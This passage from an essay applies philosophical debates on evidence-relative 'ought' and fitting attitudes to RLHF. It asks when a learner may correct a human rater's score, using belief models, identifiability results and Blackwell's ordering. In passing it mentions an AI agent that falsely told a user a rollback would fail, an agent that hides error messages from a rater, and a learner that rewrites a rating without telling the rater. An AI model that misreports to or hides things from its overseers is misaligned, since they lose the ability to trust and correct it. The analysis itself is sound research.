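Kiesewetter's proposed solution is that what someone ought to do at a given time depends on the evidence available to them at that time, whenever the statement about it is made. By the time Jill reaches for a drug, her colleague will have told her that C is the cure. His statement that she ought to give C is therefore literally true when he makes it, partly because it gives her this evidence. Jill was also wrong to conclude that she ought to give A, so they did disagree.

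He gives independent reasons for this choice of time. When we judge a past decision, we don't fault someone for failing to act on a fact she learned years later. And if Jill knows that others in the room know which drug is the cure, it would be odd for her to announce that she ought to give A. She should say that she doesn't yet know what she ought to do. That makes sense if what she ought to do depends on what she can learn before she acts, but not if it depends on what she knows as she speaks.

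Kolodny and MacFarlane object that this makes advice strangely indirect. An adviser who knows that C is the cure concludes that Jill ought to give it without first asking whether his words will affect her. Kiesewetter answers that a condition can be necessary even if no one considers it when reasoning. For example, it can be true that Jill ought to give C only if she is alive, but her adviser doesn't check this before advising her.

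Cases where the information doesn't get through are more difficult. Kiesewetter holds that if the colleague is out of earshot, Jill ought to give A, because anything else would be too risky for her. The colleague will regret that he can't reach her, but on reflection he should agree.

If she hears him but distrusts him, what she ought to do depends on whether she has good reason for the distrust. If she has none, she is failing to use evidence available to her. She ought to give C, and his statement that she ought to is true. If she does have good reason, his word is not enough evidence that C is the cure. She ought to give A, and his statement that she ought to give C is false even though C would cure the patient. Jason Lemkin could have been in this position after Replit's agent wrongly told him that a rollback would not work. If the same agent had then assured him that all the data was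 safe, he would have had some reason to doubt it.

Finally, a bystander may know that C is the cure and keep it to himself. Kiesewetter accepts that this bystander could truly tell Jill, "You ought to give A," and offers two reasons why the remark sounds terrible. First, the bystander ought to share what he knows, and then he could truly say that she ought to give C. Second, telling people what they ought to do normally suggests that one is relying on the best information that can be made available to them, so the remark is misleading even though it is true.

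A rating should be judged against the evidence Ana has when she gives it. If the learner shows her the log before she submits her score, and she has no reason to distrust it or think it incomplete, the learner can correctly tell her that disapproval would be a mistake. If the learner shows her the log the following week, she may have reason to give a new score, but the old one was not mistaken if it fit the evidence she had at the time.

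Jill could get her answer right just as easily by destroying evidence, which might seem to make ignorance too convenient. Kiesewetter therefore revises the view for decisions that lie ahead. What Jill ought to do tomorrow depends on the evidence she would have by then if she looked for it as she ought to. Suppose a night in the library would reveal the cure, and her evidence this evening supports going. Then it is already true this evening that she ought to give C tomorrow. If she stays at home until it is too late to find out, it will be true in the morning that she ought to give A.

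Under this revision, if Ana could have looked in the backup folder in ten seconds and had reason to, then before she rated the deletion she should have been aiming for the score that the folder would support. A perspectivist can criticise her for not looking, without appealing to anything that only the learner knew.

But the revision does not explain how an adviser helps, because Jill might have looked everywhere she should and still not have found what her colleague knows. Kiesewetter concedes that, strictly speaking, the colleague does not help her find the true answer to "What ought I to do?" by sharing what he knows, since she could have found a different true answer without him. He helps her make John better, which is what she cares about. Kiesewetter takes this idea from *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (Björnsson and Finlay 2010). His perspectivism therefore still contains something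 objective, namely the good that people are trying to achieve when they deliberate.

Other perspectivists also count facts that a person could grasp but hasn't. Fassio, in *Perspectivism, Accessibility and the Failure of Conjunction Agglomeration*, distinguishes these views from those that count only facts she has grasped. An example from Errol Lord supports the broader view. A man is reading a magazine when his wife, ten feet away, clearly tells him that he has to pick up their son. He doesn't take it in, but it still seems that he ought to pick up the boy. Similarly, a log that is open on Ana's screen could count against her disapproval even if she never looked at it.

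Thomson came to hold a much wider view, that a person ought to do something only if some human being could know that she ought to. This allows for the colleague's advice, since a human being does know that C is the cure. But as Kiesewetter points out, it also brings back the problem with the three drugs. If Jill knew that somebody knew the cure, she would again know that A was not the drug she ought to give.

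Fassio raises a further problem for views that count facts a person could grasp. A person may be able to learn either of two facts but not both, for example because her attention is limited. Each fact alone may support a different act, and the two together may support a third. Suppose Ana has time to read only one of two log files before she rates the deletion. One records a completed backup, and the other records that the backup disk later failed. She could find support for approval or for disapproval, but if the two files together supported a third score, she could not reach it. Fassio argues that these views have no good answer to what a person in this position ought to do.

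### Contextualism and relativism

Björnsson and Finlay defend contextualism, the view that an "ought" statement is incomplete until its context supplies a body of information. When Jill reasons alone, that information is what she knows. When she talks the problem over with a colleague, it is usually everything the two of them know. So if she tells him she ought to give A, her statement is already false, and he contradicts her when he says no.

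Kolodny and MacFarlane object that advice may come from someone nobody expected, such as a physicist who arrives at the flooding mine by helicopter. If the agent's statement about what he ought to do already covered whatever any newcomer might know, he was irresponsible to make it. If it did not, the physicist is talking about something else. Björnsson and Finlay think a contextualist can accept either alternative. The agent may be asking what he ought to do given the fullest information he will have by the time he must decide, and he can reasonably, though wrongly, expect to learn nothing new. Even if he meant only his own information, the physicist puts him in a better position to save lives.

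Kolodny and MacFarlane's own view is relativism, which holds that "Jill ought to give A" makes the same claim whoever says it, but that the truth of the claim depends on the information of whoever is assessing it. The claim is true given Jill's information and false given her colleague's, so they disagree about one claim even though neither has misjudged it given their own information. Björnsson and Finlay reply that this does not explain why Jill should listen to her colleague, since he has told her what is true relative to his information when she wanted to know what was true relative to hers.

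But contextualists have to explain why people say "no" and "that's false" to statements that were true relative to the speaker's information. Björnsson and Finlay point out that such replies are often about something other than what the speaker asserted. If someone says, "I was told that Sally stole the money", the answer "Yes, that's true, she did" is about the theft, not what the speaker was told. An adviser who says "no" may likewise be rejecting what Jill is about to do. Similarly, when the learner calls Ana's disapproval mistaken, it may be rejecting the lesson her rating would teach the agent, while accepting that her reaction suited her evidence.

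They also note that people change standards once a decision is over. After the rescue, when everyone knows where the miners were, it is still natural to say that the man who left both shafts open did what he ought to have done. A learner correcting a rating is both looking back and planning ahead, so it can sensibly treat Ana as right to mark down the deletion and still have the agent go on clearing out files that have copies elsewhere.

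Having different information is not always enough to correct someone. In another of their cases, an onlooker knows that the agent has just been told where the miners are, but not what he was told. The safe option is best on her own information, but she would say he was wrong if he chose it, because she defers to his better information. Similarly, a learner with reason to think that Ana knows something missing from the log should not call her mistaken merely because its own evidence supports +0.75.

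Relativists can say the same if they let an assessor judge by someone else's information. Björnsson and Finlay conclude that the debate may be a stalemate, and they suspect that the two theories differ mainly in how they use the technical term "proposition". For a learner, both theories require saying whose information a correction uses.

### Whether fit depends on evidence

These arguments are mostly about acts, but Ana's disapproval is a reaction. If a reaction is fitting when it matches what its object is really like, then her evidence should make no difference to whether her disapproval fits. Conor McHugh and Jonathan Way, who explain all normative claims through fitting attitudes, write that fittingness is "widely assumed to be objective" (quoted in Howard's *Getting Attitudes Right*). On their account, a belief is fitting if it is true, and fear is fitting if its object is fearsome.

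Howard is less sure that the same goes for reasoning. McHugh and Way judge reasoning by whether it preserves fit, so a pattern of reasoning is good if its conclusion is normally fitting when its starting points are. Someone who has just eaten a burrito might infer that she will soon be full, when in fact the burrito is going to make her sick. Howard suggests that whether she reasoned well might depend instead on whether she should have suspected the burrito. One could use either test to judge Ana, who reasons from the absence of any sign of a backup to the conclusion that the file is lost.

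Naar (2021), in *The fittingness of emotions*, challenges the comparison with truth. Admiration based on misleading evidence, like Bashir's anger, seems inappropriate in one way but appropriate from the person's own perspective. It makes no clear sense to say that a belief is objectively true but subjectively false, whereas justification can be objective or subjective. A man who calls the police on an apparent thief may have had no objective reason to call, but very good reason from his own perspective. Naar concludes that an emotion's appropriateness depends on what counts in favour of the emotion, not on whether it represents its object correctly. He mostly assumes that this relation is objective too, but adds that if only reasons within a person's perspective are genuine reasons, appropriateness may well be limited to that perspective in the same way.

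In his doctoral thesis, *Fittingness and Other Normative Categories*, Ronan Ó Maonaile (2025) argues that whatever supports perspectivism about "ought" supports it equally about fit. He does not claim to have established perspectivism about either. In one of his examples, a nineteenth-century chemist, John, presents groundbreaking research to the Royal Society. The fellows admire him, but they do not know that his housekeeper, Marie, did most of the work and that he has taken the credit. Their admiration seems fitting given what they know, but unfitting given what he did.

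Admiring John may be subjectively fitting but objectively unfitting. Ó Maonaile asks which matters more, as Ross did about acts, because the distinction alone does not tell us whether John is admirable. The example seems to favour the objectivist. If the fellows found out about Marie, they would surely conclude that John had never been admirable, rather than that he had stopped being so.

Ó Maonaile argues mainly from rationality and from what a person can respond to. In an example he takes from Brad Hooker, Amir lives several centuries ago and gets letters from his sister on the other side of the world. She is miserable, but she lies and writes that she has a happy family and many friends. Amir trusts her, so pleasure is his only rational response. If a reaction can be fitting only when it is rational, sadness cannot be the fitting response for Amir, even though his sister is miserable.

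An objectivist should reject that condition. A belief based on a wild guess can be true but irrational, so if truth makes beliefs fitting, a belief can be fitting without being rational. Ó Maonaile supports the condition with cases where fit and rationality go together, as when danger makes fear both fitting and rational. He also admits that the argument may seem to beg the question, since what is rational plainly depends on a person's epistemic position.

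His other argument is that a feature can make a reaction fitting only if the person can react to it, which requires being aware of it. Way and Whiting (2016), in *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance*, find an ambiguity in this kind of argument about acts. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, can serve in the sense that she knows how, but she cannot serve during the flight. Perhaps reasons must be considerations that a person is able to respond to in general, but it doesn't follow that she must be in a position to respond to each of them at the moment. Ana can respond to the fact that a backup exists, and she approves of deletions when she knows of one. Her not knowing about this backup doesn't settle whether it made her disapproval unfitting.

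Ó Maonaile does not extend perspectivism to value. He describes a security guard who sends people down an outside staircase, hears it collapse, and has every reason to think they are dead. But the staircase caught on a ledge, and firefighters rescued everyone. It would be irrational for the guard to approve of what happened, but the outcome is good. So even if Ana's disapproval was fitting given what she knew, the deletion may have been worth +1.

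If he is right about both fit and value, fitting reactions are a less direct guide to value than they first seemed. Amir's pleasure could be fitting even though his sister's life is going badly. To estimate the value of a deletion, a learner would then have to look beyond the fitting reaction to the facts the rater lacked.

Under objectivism about reactions, the agent's own evidence can also matter. Chen is blameless for flipping the switch, so blaming her would be unfitting given all the facts, which include what she knew. Under Ana's rule, the score depends only on whether a copy survives, regardless of what the agent knew. If she had been rating the agent's judgment, the learner would need to find out whether the agent checked the log before deleting the file. Deleting it without checking might then deserve a low score even if a backup existed.

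### Rewriting a rating without telling the rater

Now suppose the backup exists and Ana's evidence supports her credence of 0.1. The learner replaces her −3.5 with +0.75 in its training data and never tells her. If we apply the views about "ought" to her reaction, they differ on whether it was mistaken and on what the new label records.

| View | Was Ana's disapproval mistaken? | What the +0.75 records |
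|---|---|---|
| Objectivism | Yes, though she is not to blame | The learner's estimate of the score that fits the deletion |
| Perspectivism, in Kiesewetter's version | No | A score that suits the learner's evidence, not Ana's |
| Two senses | Objectively yes, subjectively no | Either of the above, depending on the sense intended |
| Contextualism | Not relative to her information, but yes relative to the learner's | What Ana's values support on the learner's information |
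| Relativism | Yes as the learner assesses it, no as she does | A verdict that is right as the learner assesses it, and open to reassessment |

On Kiesewetter's view, a silent learner resembles the bystander who knows the cure. It could truly say that Ana was right to disapprove, and still train the agent on approval. There is no contradiction in this as long as the learner treats the approval as its own judgment of the deletion. It would be wrong to file the new score as Ana's reaction, or as the one she ought to have had. That would have been true only if the log had been available to her. (Whether it would be better to tell her is a separate, practical question.)

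An objectivist doesn't have this difficulty and can say that the label is about the deletion itself. But +0.75 is only the learner's estimate of the fitting score, and it may be a reaction that nobody had. If the learner presents it as Ana's opinion, it misreports her, even if it has judged the deletion well.

The label of +0.75 matches how Ana would have reacted to hearing about the log if her doubt came only from not knowing how anyone backs up the machine, and if she would have trusted the log as much as the learner does. But if she remembers last week's failed backup, she would have weighed that against the log and might have given a different score. In that case, the label combines her values with evidence that leaves out something she knows. By rewriting her rating without telling her, the learner loses the chance to find out.

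The proposal that there are two senses is more useful here than it was to Jill, because she had to choose one drug, while a data set can hold two numbers. The learner can keep −3.5 as what Ana reported and store +0.75 as its estimate of what the deletion was worth. Which number it should use depends on the purpose. To teach the agent which deletions are worth making, it needs the estimate of worth. Perspectivists need not object, since Kiesewetter holds that deliberation aims at the objective good, and Ó Maonaile holds that value is independent of anyone's evidence. The fact-relative standard is therefore the right one for that purpose, whichever view is correct about Ana's reaction.

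Ana's own evidence is the better standard for judging whether she is a careful rater. A correction toward that standard would not use the backup log. To make it, the learner would need to know what Ana had seen and how sure she was, but it has only the number she gave.

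## Working out what the rater believed and valued

To turn Ana's −3.5 into +0.75, the learner needs to know three things besides the score itself: whether the file has a copy, how likely Ana thought that was, and how she would score the deletion in each case. The example has supplied these so far, but a real learner would have to estimate them. The substitution claim is about the first estimate. But the corrected score also depends on the learner's estimates of what Ana believed and what she values, and the learner can be wrong about either while being right about the copy.

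### Ratings as sums over features

Lang and colleagues introduced the idea of modelling the rater's beliefs to interpret her feedback correctly. In their model, the rater assigns a probability to every complete sequence of events that could have produced what she saw. Lang and Forré think it is unrealistic that people form such beliefs, so they rebuild the model around features, the higher-level properties of an episode that matter to the rater.

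In their version, every episode has a true strength for each feature, for example 1 if a robot hand grasped a ball and 0 if it didn't. The rater sees some observation of the episode and forms her own belief about the strengths. She can be wrong because the observation leaves something out, or because she can't judge what is in front of her, as when someone reads a mathematical proof that is beyond her. She also places a value on each feature. The true worth of the episode and her rating are then two sums over the same values:

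true worth = sum of (true strength × value) over all features

rating = sum of (believed strength × value) over all features

Correction is possible because the values are the same in both lines. If the learner can work out the values from the ratings, it can replace the believed strengths with the true ones and recalculate.

Ana's case needs two features, "deletes a file that has a copy" and "deletes a file that has no copy", with values of +1 and −4. If the backup exists, the true strengths are 1 and 0, and the deletion is worth +1. Ana believes the strengths are 0.1 and 0.9, so she rates the deletion −3.5.

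### The robot hand

The evaluators who praised a robot hand for grasping a ball, when it was only in front of the ball, show how the inference works and where it can get stuck. The numbers here are invented. Suppose the rater cares about two features, whether the hand is near the ball and whether it has grasped it. The camera always faces the hand from the front, so a hand that is merely near the ball looks as if it has grasped it. The true strengths are 1 for "near" and 0 for "grasped", but the rater believes in 1 and 1, and gives a rating of 5. The learner can conclude only that

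value of "near" + value of "grasped" = 5

Even if the learner knows exactly where the hand was and what the rater believed, it can't correct this rating. The correct score is the value of "near" alone. That could be 1 if grasping is worth 4, or 5 if grasping is worth nothing. It could even be −2 if grasping is worth 7.

More ratings from the front camera would only repeat the same equation, so the camera fails a kind of identifiability test. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call a model of preferences identifiable if an unlimited supply of the preferences it generates would be enough to recover a reward function equivalent to the true one.

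Now suppose a second camera films from the side. In one episode the rater sees a hand near the ball but not holding it, and she gives a rating of 1. So "near" is worth 1 and "grasped" is worth 4, and the learner can replace the first rating of 5 with a 1. It can do this without a side view of the first episode and without the rater discovering her mistake.

### When the ambiguity disappears

Lang and Forré call what remains open the ambiguity. It is the set of all differences between the true worth of episodes and any other assignment of worth that would have produced exactly the same ratings. They prove that

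ambiguity = Λ(ker(E) ∩ V)

Here E maps values to ratings using the believed strengths, and Λ maps values to true worth using the true strengths. V is the set of valuations that the learner considers possible before seeing any ratings. The kernel, ker(E), contains every change in the values that leaves all ratings unchanged. With only the front camera, one such change adds 3 to the value of "near" and subtracts 3 from the value of "grasped". This leaves the worth of a real grasp at 5 but raises the worth of a near miss by 3, so the ambiguity is not zero.

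They call a belief model complete if the ambiguity vanishes, meaning that every possible change in values that leaves all the ratings the same also leaves the true worth of every episode the same. A sufficient condition is that the true strengths of each possible episode can be produced by scaling and adding the strengths the rater believed in when she gave her ratings. This condition is also necessary if the learner rules out no valuations in advance. The side camera meets it for a near miss, which has strengths (1, 0), because it led the rater to believe in exactly those strengths. The front camera does not, because it led her only to (1, 1), and no multiple of (1, 1) is (1, 0).

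Prior knowledge of the rater's values can replace a missing rating. In one of their examples, a child, Alice, scores four stories that differ in rule-breaking, non-linear storytelling, scariness and moral lessons. Her scores of −3, 1, 0 and 4 are enough to work out that she values the four features at −2, 2, 1 and −1. The learner could leave out one of the stories if it already knew that the values children place on moral lessons and scariness are always equal and opposite.

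The rater doesn't have to be right about everything. In another example, an evaluator scores four pieces of code and misses a security flaw in one of them. Since none of the code looks flawed to her, her scores don't show how she values flaws, and a learner could reward flawed code. Scoring a fifth piece in which she does notice a flaw removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the first flaw. She only needs to recognise each kind of problem sometimes, as long as the learner knows when she does.

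Lang and colleagues tested this on simulated raters, using two settings of each of their two software-installation examples. A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs never found the best behaviour, while one that was told those beliefs found it in three of the four cases. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had suppressed the error messages, so her choices determined only an average of the two values. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because some ambiguity remained there too. These results show that knowing the rater's beliefs can help a great deal, but they don't show how a learner could learn those beliefs.

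### Where the learner's view of the facts comes in

Lang and Forré take the true strengths as given, and their theorems guarantee the correct score for a learner that knows what happened. Ana's learner doesn't know, so it has to use estimates of the strengths from its own evidence, 0.95 and 0.05, and arrives at +0.75.

Yet the learner can find out what Ana values without settling what happened. To solve for the values, it uses only her ratings and the strengths she believed in. If it knows that she thought the file was probably lost, it can count her −3.5 as evidence of how she feels about probable losses, and this is correct whether or not the file is lost. It has to take a view on the backup only when it gives this particular deletion a score, or when the agent is deciding whether to delete something else. A learner that is only after her values can therefore avoid putting its own evidence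 about the backup in place of hers. (In practice its evidence may come back in indirectly, because it will often have to infer what she believed from what it thinks she saw.)

Lang and Forré suggest that a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI system, could supply the true strengths. They assume a model capable enough to judge even whether a difficult mathematical conjecture is true. That capability helps less with Ana's file, because a mathematician can prove a theorem by reasoning alone, but if the log is wrong, reasoning about it won't show what is on the backup drive.

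### Different raters with the same score

So far the learner has known what the rater believed. In reality it has to infer this too, and Ana's score fits many combinations of beliefs and values. The table compares her with three other people who would also have typed −3.5.

| Rater | Credence in a backup | Her score if a copy exists | Her score if none exists | Correction due if the backup exists |
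|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.1 | +1 | −4 | Up by 4.5 |
| Knows of the backup and dislikes deletions | 1 | −3.5 | any | None |
| Doubts the backup but dislikes all deletions equally | 0.1 | −3.5 | −3.5 | None |
| Wanted the file gone for good and reads the scale backwards | 0.1 | −1 | +4 | Up by 2.5 |

The second rater has made no mistake. She may want the agent to ask before it deletes anything, whether or not there is a copy. A learner that treats her as if she were Ana will raise her score to about +0.75 and teach the agent to do something she objects to, with the change labeled as a factual correction. The third rater does have a false belief, but it doesn't affect her score. To justify a correction, the learner therefore has to establish both that the rater was misinformed and that she would have scored the episode differently if she had known the facts.

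The fourth rater would have given +3.5 if she had understood the scale, since 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.5. Her case is less likely than the others, but a learner can't rule it out from the number alone.

### Separating beliefs from values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observed behaviour is enough by itself to settle which of these people the learner is dealing with. They describe a person by a reward function, which contains what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour. The planner includes all her reasoning, biases and false beliefs. Even if the learner knew what she would do in every situation, every reward function would be compatible with that knowledge, because for each one there is some planner that leads from it to her behaviour. For example, a planner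 could ignore the reward function and always produce the behaviour she actually shows.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the learner can't avoid absurd planners like this one by preferring simpler explanations, because absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person values nothing and just behaves as she does. Another is that she values each thing she does for its own sake and always chooses perfectly. A third is that she values the opposite of everything she does and always chooses the worst option. Any sensible explanation also has a counterpart of about the same complexity that reverses both her values and her way of pursuing them, much like the rater who reads the scale backwards. This part of the argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity, and they give informal arguments, not a proof, that sensible explanations are more complex.

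Their result covers every kind of irrationality, so it is broader than the problem of false beliefs. The learner can rule out some possible raters if it assumes that a rater always reports the expected worth under her beliefs. Her rating must then lie between the score she would give the deletion if there was a copy and the score she would give if there wasn't, so someone whose scores are +1 and −3 can't have given −3.5. But this assumption still allows the first three raters in the table, and whether to correct the score depends on which of them gave it.

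People can tell whether someone is misinformed or wants something unusual, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann think this is because people share what they call normative assumptions, beliefs about which values are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. These can't come from observing behaviour alone. For example, most people who know about office work would reasonably guess that Ana doesn't mind losing a duplicate, but they would be relying on their own assumptions rather than on her score.

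Economists deal with the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) survey methods from economics and machine learning. One can treat a person's rewards as known and infer her beliefs, as with tennis players choosing how to serve, or treat her beliefs as correct and infer her rewards. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer route preferences. A driver who never takes a faster road may dislike it or may not have heard of it, and telling which requires an assumption about what drivers know. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption can still fit the behaviour perfectly.

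Both approaches can be applied to Ana. If the learner treats her beliefs as correct, it takes −3.5 as the value of what actually happened, as ordinary RLHF does, and has nothing to correct. To treat her values as known, the learner needs cases where it can be confident what she believed. Suppose she once scored a deletion at +1 after opening the backup folder and finding a copy, and another at −4 after finding none. If she values this file in the same way, her −3.5 implies a credence of 0.1 that a copy existed.

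The learner has then separated her belief from her values by assuming that the three files mattered equally to her, that she used the scale the same way each time, and that she believed what she had just seen. These assumptions are plausible, and the learner could look for evidence against them, for example in how she scores files of different importance. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that such inferences always need a premise about the rater that her ratings don't supply, but it doesn't make the inferences unreasonable.

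### Beliefs about what the agent can do

Ana may have been wrong about what happened, but raters can also be wrong about what an agent can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater who thinks the trained car will drive perfectly prefers the short road. If the car is less skilled than she thinks, her preference may lead it to drive off the cliff, even though she was right about everything in the video.

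They tested whether such beliefs affect preferences by recruiting 259 people to compare videos from a driving simulator. Some first watched the car drive safely and overtake a slower vehicle. Others saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no introductory video. Each participant then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving along the same route, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. The researchers removed participants who failed attention checks, leaving 146, and then evened out the groups to 46 people each. They used only answers given with extreme confidence and averaged these for each person.

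People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen the safe video (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This measures how often a person from one group scores higher than a person from the other, minus how often the reverse happens, so 0 would mean no difference. The control group did not differ significantly from either of the others. This is evidence that two opposite videos can lead people to different preferences, but not that either video changes what people would otherwise have preferred. The confidence filter is also a weakness, because the videos may have affected how confident people felt.

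The researchers assigned participants to groups at random, so the groups' values should have been similar on average before they watched the videos. A learner that received only their answers would not know about the videos, and could easily conclude that one group cared more about safety. The researchers face a similar problem, since watching a crash might make people care more about safety as well as trust the car less. To check that beliefs had changed, they asked participants which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. The answers showed more concern after the crash video. This supports the researchers' interpretation, though participants' values may also have changed.

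Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on how much such a mistake can cost. Let δ be the gap between how good the rater thinks an action is, given what she expects the agent to do afterwards, and how good she would think it if she had the ideal beliefs about the agent. Let γ be the discount factor, a number below 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Then

return of the trained agent ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

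With a gap of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent loses at most 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the limit is 100, because in the worst case the agent meets the misjudged situation repeatedly. If it rarely meets that situation, a tighter bound applies. The proof assumes that preferences contain no noise, that the agent learns a separate action for each situation, and that it respects every preference. Modern AI systems generalise from one situation to another, so the bound doesn't directly apply to them.

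One experiment, in a simulated grid with cliffs, varied both how often the agent slipped and how often the rater thought it did. At three of the four slip rates, the agent's returns were highest when the rater's belief was accurate. But when the agent slipped a tenth of the time, its return was higher with a rater who thought it never slipped (3.11) than with one who knew the true rate (1.47).

Raters can even be wrong about the learner. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (2026), a human teaches a learner card-sorting rules. When the teacher's choices suggest she is wrong about what the learner already knows, and the mistake seems important enough, the learner tells her what it knows.

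These results mean that a belief model used to correct ratings may need to include more than what the rater thought had happened. By stipulation, Ana scores only the deletion itself. A real user who finds a file missing may also worry about what the agent will delete next week, and may give a lower score partly for that reason. Showing her that this file has a copy would not remove that worry.

### Building a belief model

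Nobody has a full list of the features that a rater cares about, but Lang and Forré show that the learner can use a belief model that differs from the true one, provided that it covers the true one. A model does this if, for any values the rater might have, it can reproduce both her ratings and the true worth of every episode. If the covering model is also complete, the learner will infer the correct worth. A more flexible model is more likely to cover the rater's, but it may also leave more ambiguity. In a small example with a hand and a button on a grid, the learner could recover the rater's values when it assumed that she didn't care which way round the scene was, but not without that assumption.

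To make this practical, Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of a foundation model as the features. One copy of the model processes the whole episode, and a second stands in for the rater. The stand-in could be the same model restricted to what she saw, a model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable version that might share her blind spots. The learner finds the values that best predict her ratings from the stand-in's features, then applies those values to the features of the whole episode. Lang and Forré call this preliminary and note that prompting a model to imitate people may change what it writes without changing its internal representations in the same way.

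The first version would be easy to try with Ana. The learner would leave the backup log out of the model's input while learning from her ratings, then add it when scoring the deletion. This addresses a fault in ordinary training, where a system may learn to predict her scores from information she never had.

How accurate does the stand-in have to be? Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, sufficiently small errors about the rater's beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred worth. But the size of the second error depends on how close her beliefs come to leaving an ambiguity, and Ana's come close. Suppose the learner knows that she scores a permanent loss at −4 and tries to work out from −3.5 how she would score the deletion if there was a copy. If her credence in a backup was p, the answer is

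0.5 / p − 4

This gives +1 with the correct credence of 0.1. If the learner thinks her credence was 0.05, it gets +6. If it thinks her credence was 0.15, it gets about −0.67, so overestimating by five percentage points is enough to turn approval into disapproval.

The answer is so unstable because Ana thought a copy was unlikely, which gives that possibility only a tenth of the weight in her score. This is a general problem for corrections, because the more convinced a rater is of something false, the less the learner can infer from her rating about how she values what really happened. If Ana had been certain that there was no backup, her score would have contained no information about how she values deleting files with copies, and the learner would have had to rely entirely on other ratings, such as the one she gave after opening the backup folder.

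The stand-in also has only the evidence that the learner thinks Ana saw. Suppose that without the log, the stand-in puts the chance of a backup at 0.5, while Ana puts it at 0.1 because she remembers that last week's backup failed. By the same formula, the learner will conclude that Ana would score the deletion at −3 even if there were a copy. The learner will have mistaken her knowledge of the failed backup for a dislike of deleting duplicates.

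## When a learner knows more than its rater

An objection to correcting Ana's rating depends on the learner's evidence being no better than hers, and often it is better. A learner may have read files that its rater never opened, or it may draw better conclusions from what they have both read. But a learner with better evidence than Ana may still lack some of hers, and if it assumes it has everything she has, it can discard information it needs.

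### Seeing more, inferring more and checking more

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, by Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), is about getting AI systems to report honestly what they know. It describes two ways a system can know more than the people questioning it. One is that the system may see something they can't. Until September 1846, astronomers could only infer Neptune's position from irregularities in Uranus's orbit. Then Johann Galle saw the planet through a telescope and corrected the calculated position by one degree. If the learner can open the backup log and Ana can't, it has the same kind of advantage over her.

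A system can also draw better conclusions than its rater from the same data. In another of their examples, a drone streams all its camera pictures and LiDAR readings (distances measured with laser pulses) to a human operator. The operator can't interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may judge the shape and distance of nearby objects much better.

In a footnote, Friedl and colleagues mention and set aside a system with more computing power to apply to the same model of the world. In effect, such a system has more time to check. Suppose Ana and the learner can both open two folders of ten thousand files and want to know whether every file in one has an identical copy in the other. Ana has a minute to give her rating, so she looks at five or six files, while the learner compares them all.

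We can't always tell which kind of advantage someone has. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, give the example of chicken-sexers, who, according to philosophical lore, can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to say how. Two of them look at the same chick, and one is 70 per cent confident that it is male, while the other is 90 per cent confident. They have the same sensory information but may be responding to different cues, and we probably can't separate the evidence behind either one's confidence from their response to it.

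Whether the learner should correct Ana's feedback depends on whether her doubt comes from something it has already taken into account. The learner loses no information by ignoring her if she has misread the same LiDAR points, but it loses important information if she doubts because she remembers a failed backup.

### Blackwell's ordering of information

The statistician David Blackwell worked out in the early 1950s when one source of information is better than another for every purpose. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2021), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, review his result. We can describe a source P by the probability P(y|θ) that it gives signal y when the true state of the world is θ. A source P is at least as informative as a source Q if there is a rule g such that, for every state θ and every signal z,

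Q(z|θ) = Σ g(z|y) P(y|θ), summing over all signals y

By Blackwell's theorem, one can reproduce Q by adding noise to the signals of P if and only if P is worth at least as much as Q in every decision problem, to someone who makes the best use of the signals. To add the noise, someone who knows nothing else about the world replaces each signal y from P with a signal z, drawn with probability g(z|y), and the result is exactly as reliable as Q.

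Suppose the log shows a backup for 95 per cent of files that have one and for 5 per cent of those that don't. A colleague reads the log and tells Ana what it shows, but gets it backwards one time in ten. The report is right with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. Because the report is a noisy version of the log, nobody who can read the log should prefer the report, whatever they are deciding.

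Many sources can't be ranked in this way. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) calls Blackwell's ordering demanding for that reason and proposes a more permissive one. De Oliveira and colleagues give an example in which patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu. Of the Covid patients, 90 per cent have a cough and 50 per cent have a fever. Of the flu patients, 50 per cent have a cough and 90 per cent have a fever. Giving a Covid drug to a Covid patient has a payoff of 30, and giving it to a flu patient has a payoff of −20. A doctor who goes by the cough gains 8.5 per patient on average, and one who goes by the fever gains 6.5. For a flu drug with the corresponding payoffs, going by the fever gains 8.5 and going by the cough gains 6.5. Each symptom is better for one of the decisions, so neither can be a noisy version of the other.

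Usually, neither the learner's evidence nor the rater's is just a noisy version of the other's. The log is much better than Ana's memory at showing whether a file has a copy, but it contains nothing about why she kept the file. The drone and its operator are a special case, because the operator's conclusions are a noisy version of readings that the drone also has.

A source can rank below another in Blackwell's ordering and still be useful. Suppose Ana's memory is right nine times in ten about whether a backup exists. On this one question the log ranks above her memory, since reversing the log's answer at random one time in eighteen would give a source that is also right nine times in ten. But her memory isn't a scrambled copy of the log, and because it goes wrong on different occasions, it can help the learner catch some of the log's errors. Blackwell's ordering ranks sources for a learner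 that can use only one, and a learner that has Ana's rating as well as the log can use both.

### Pooling the log with Ana's memory

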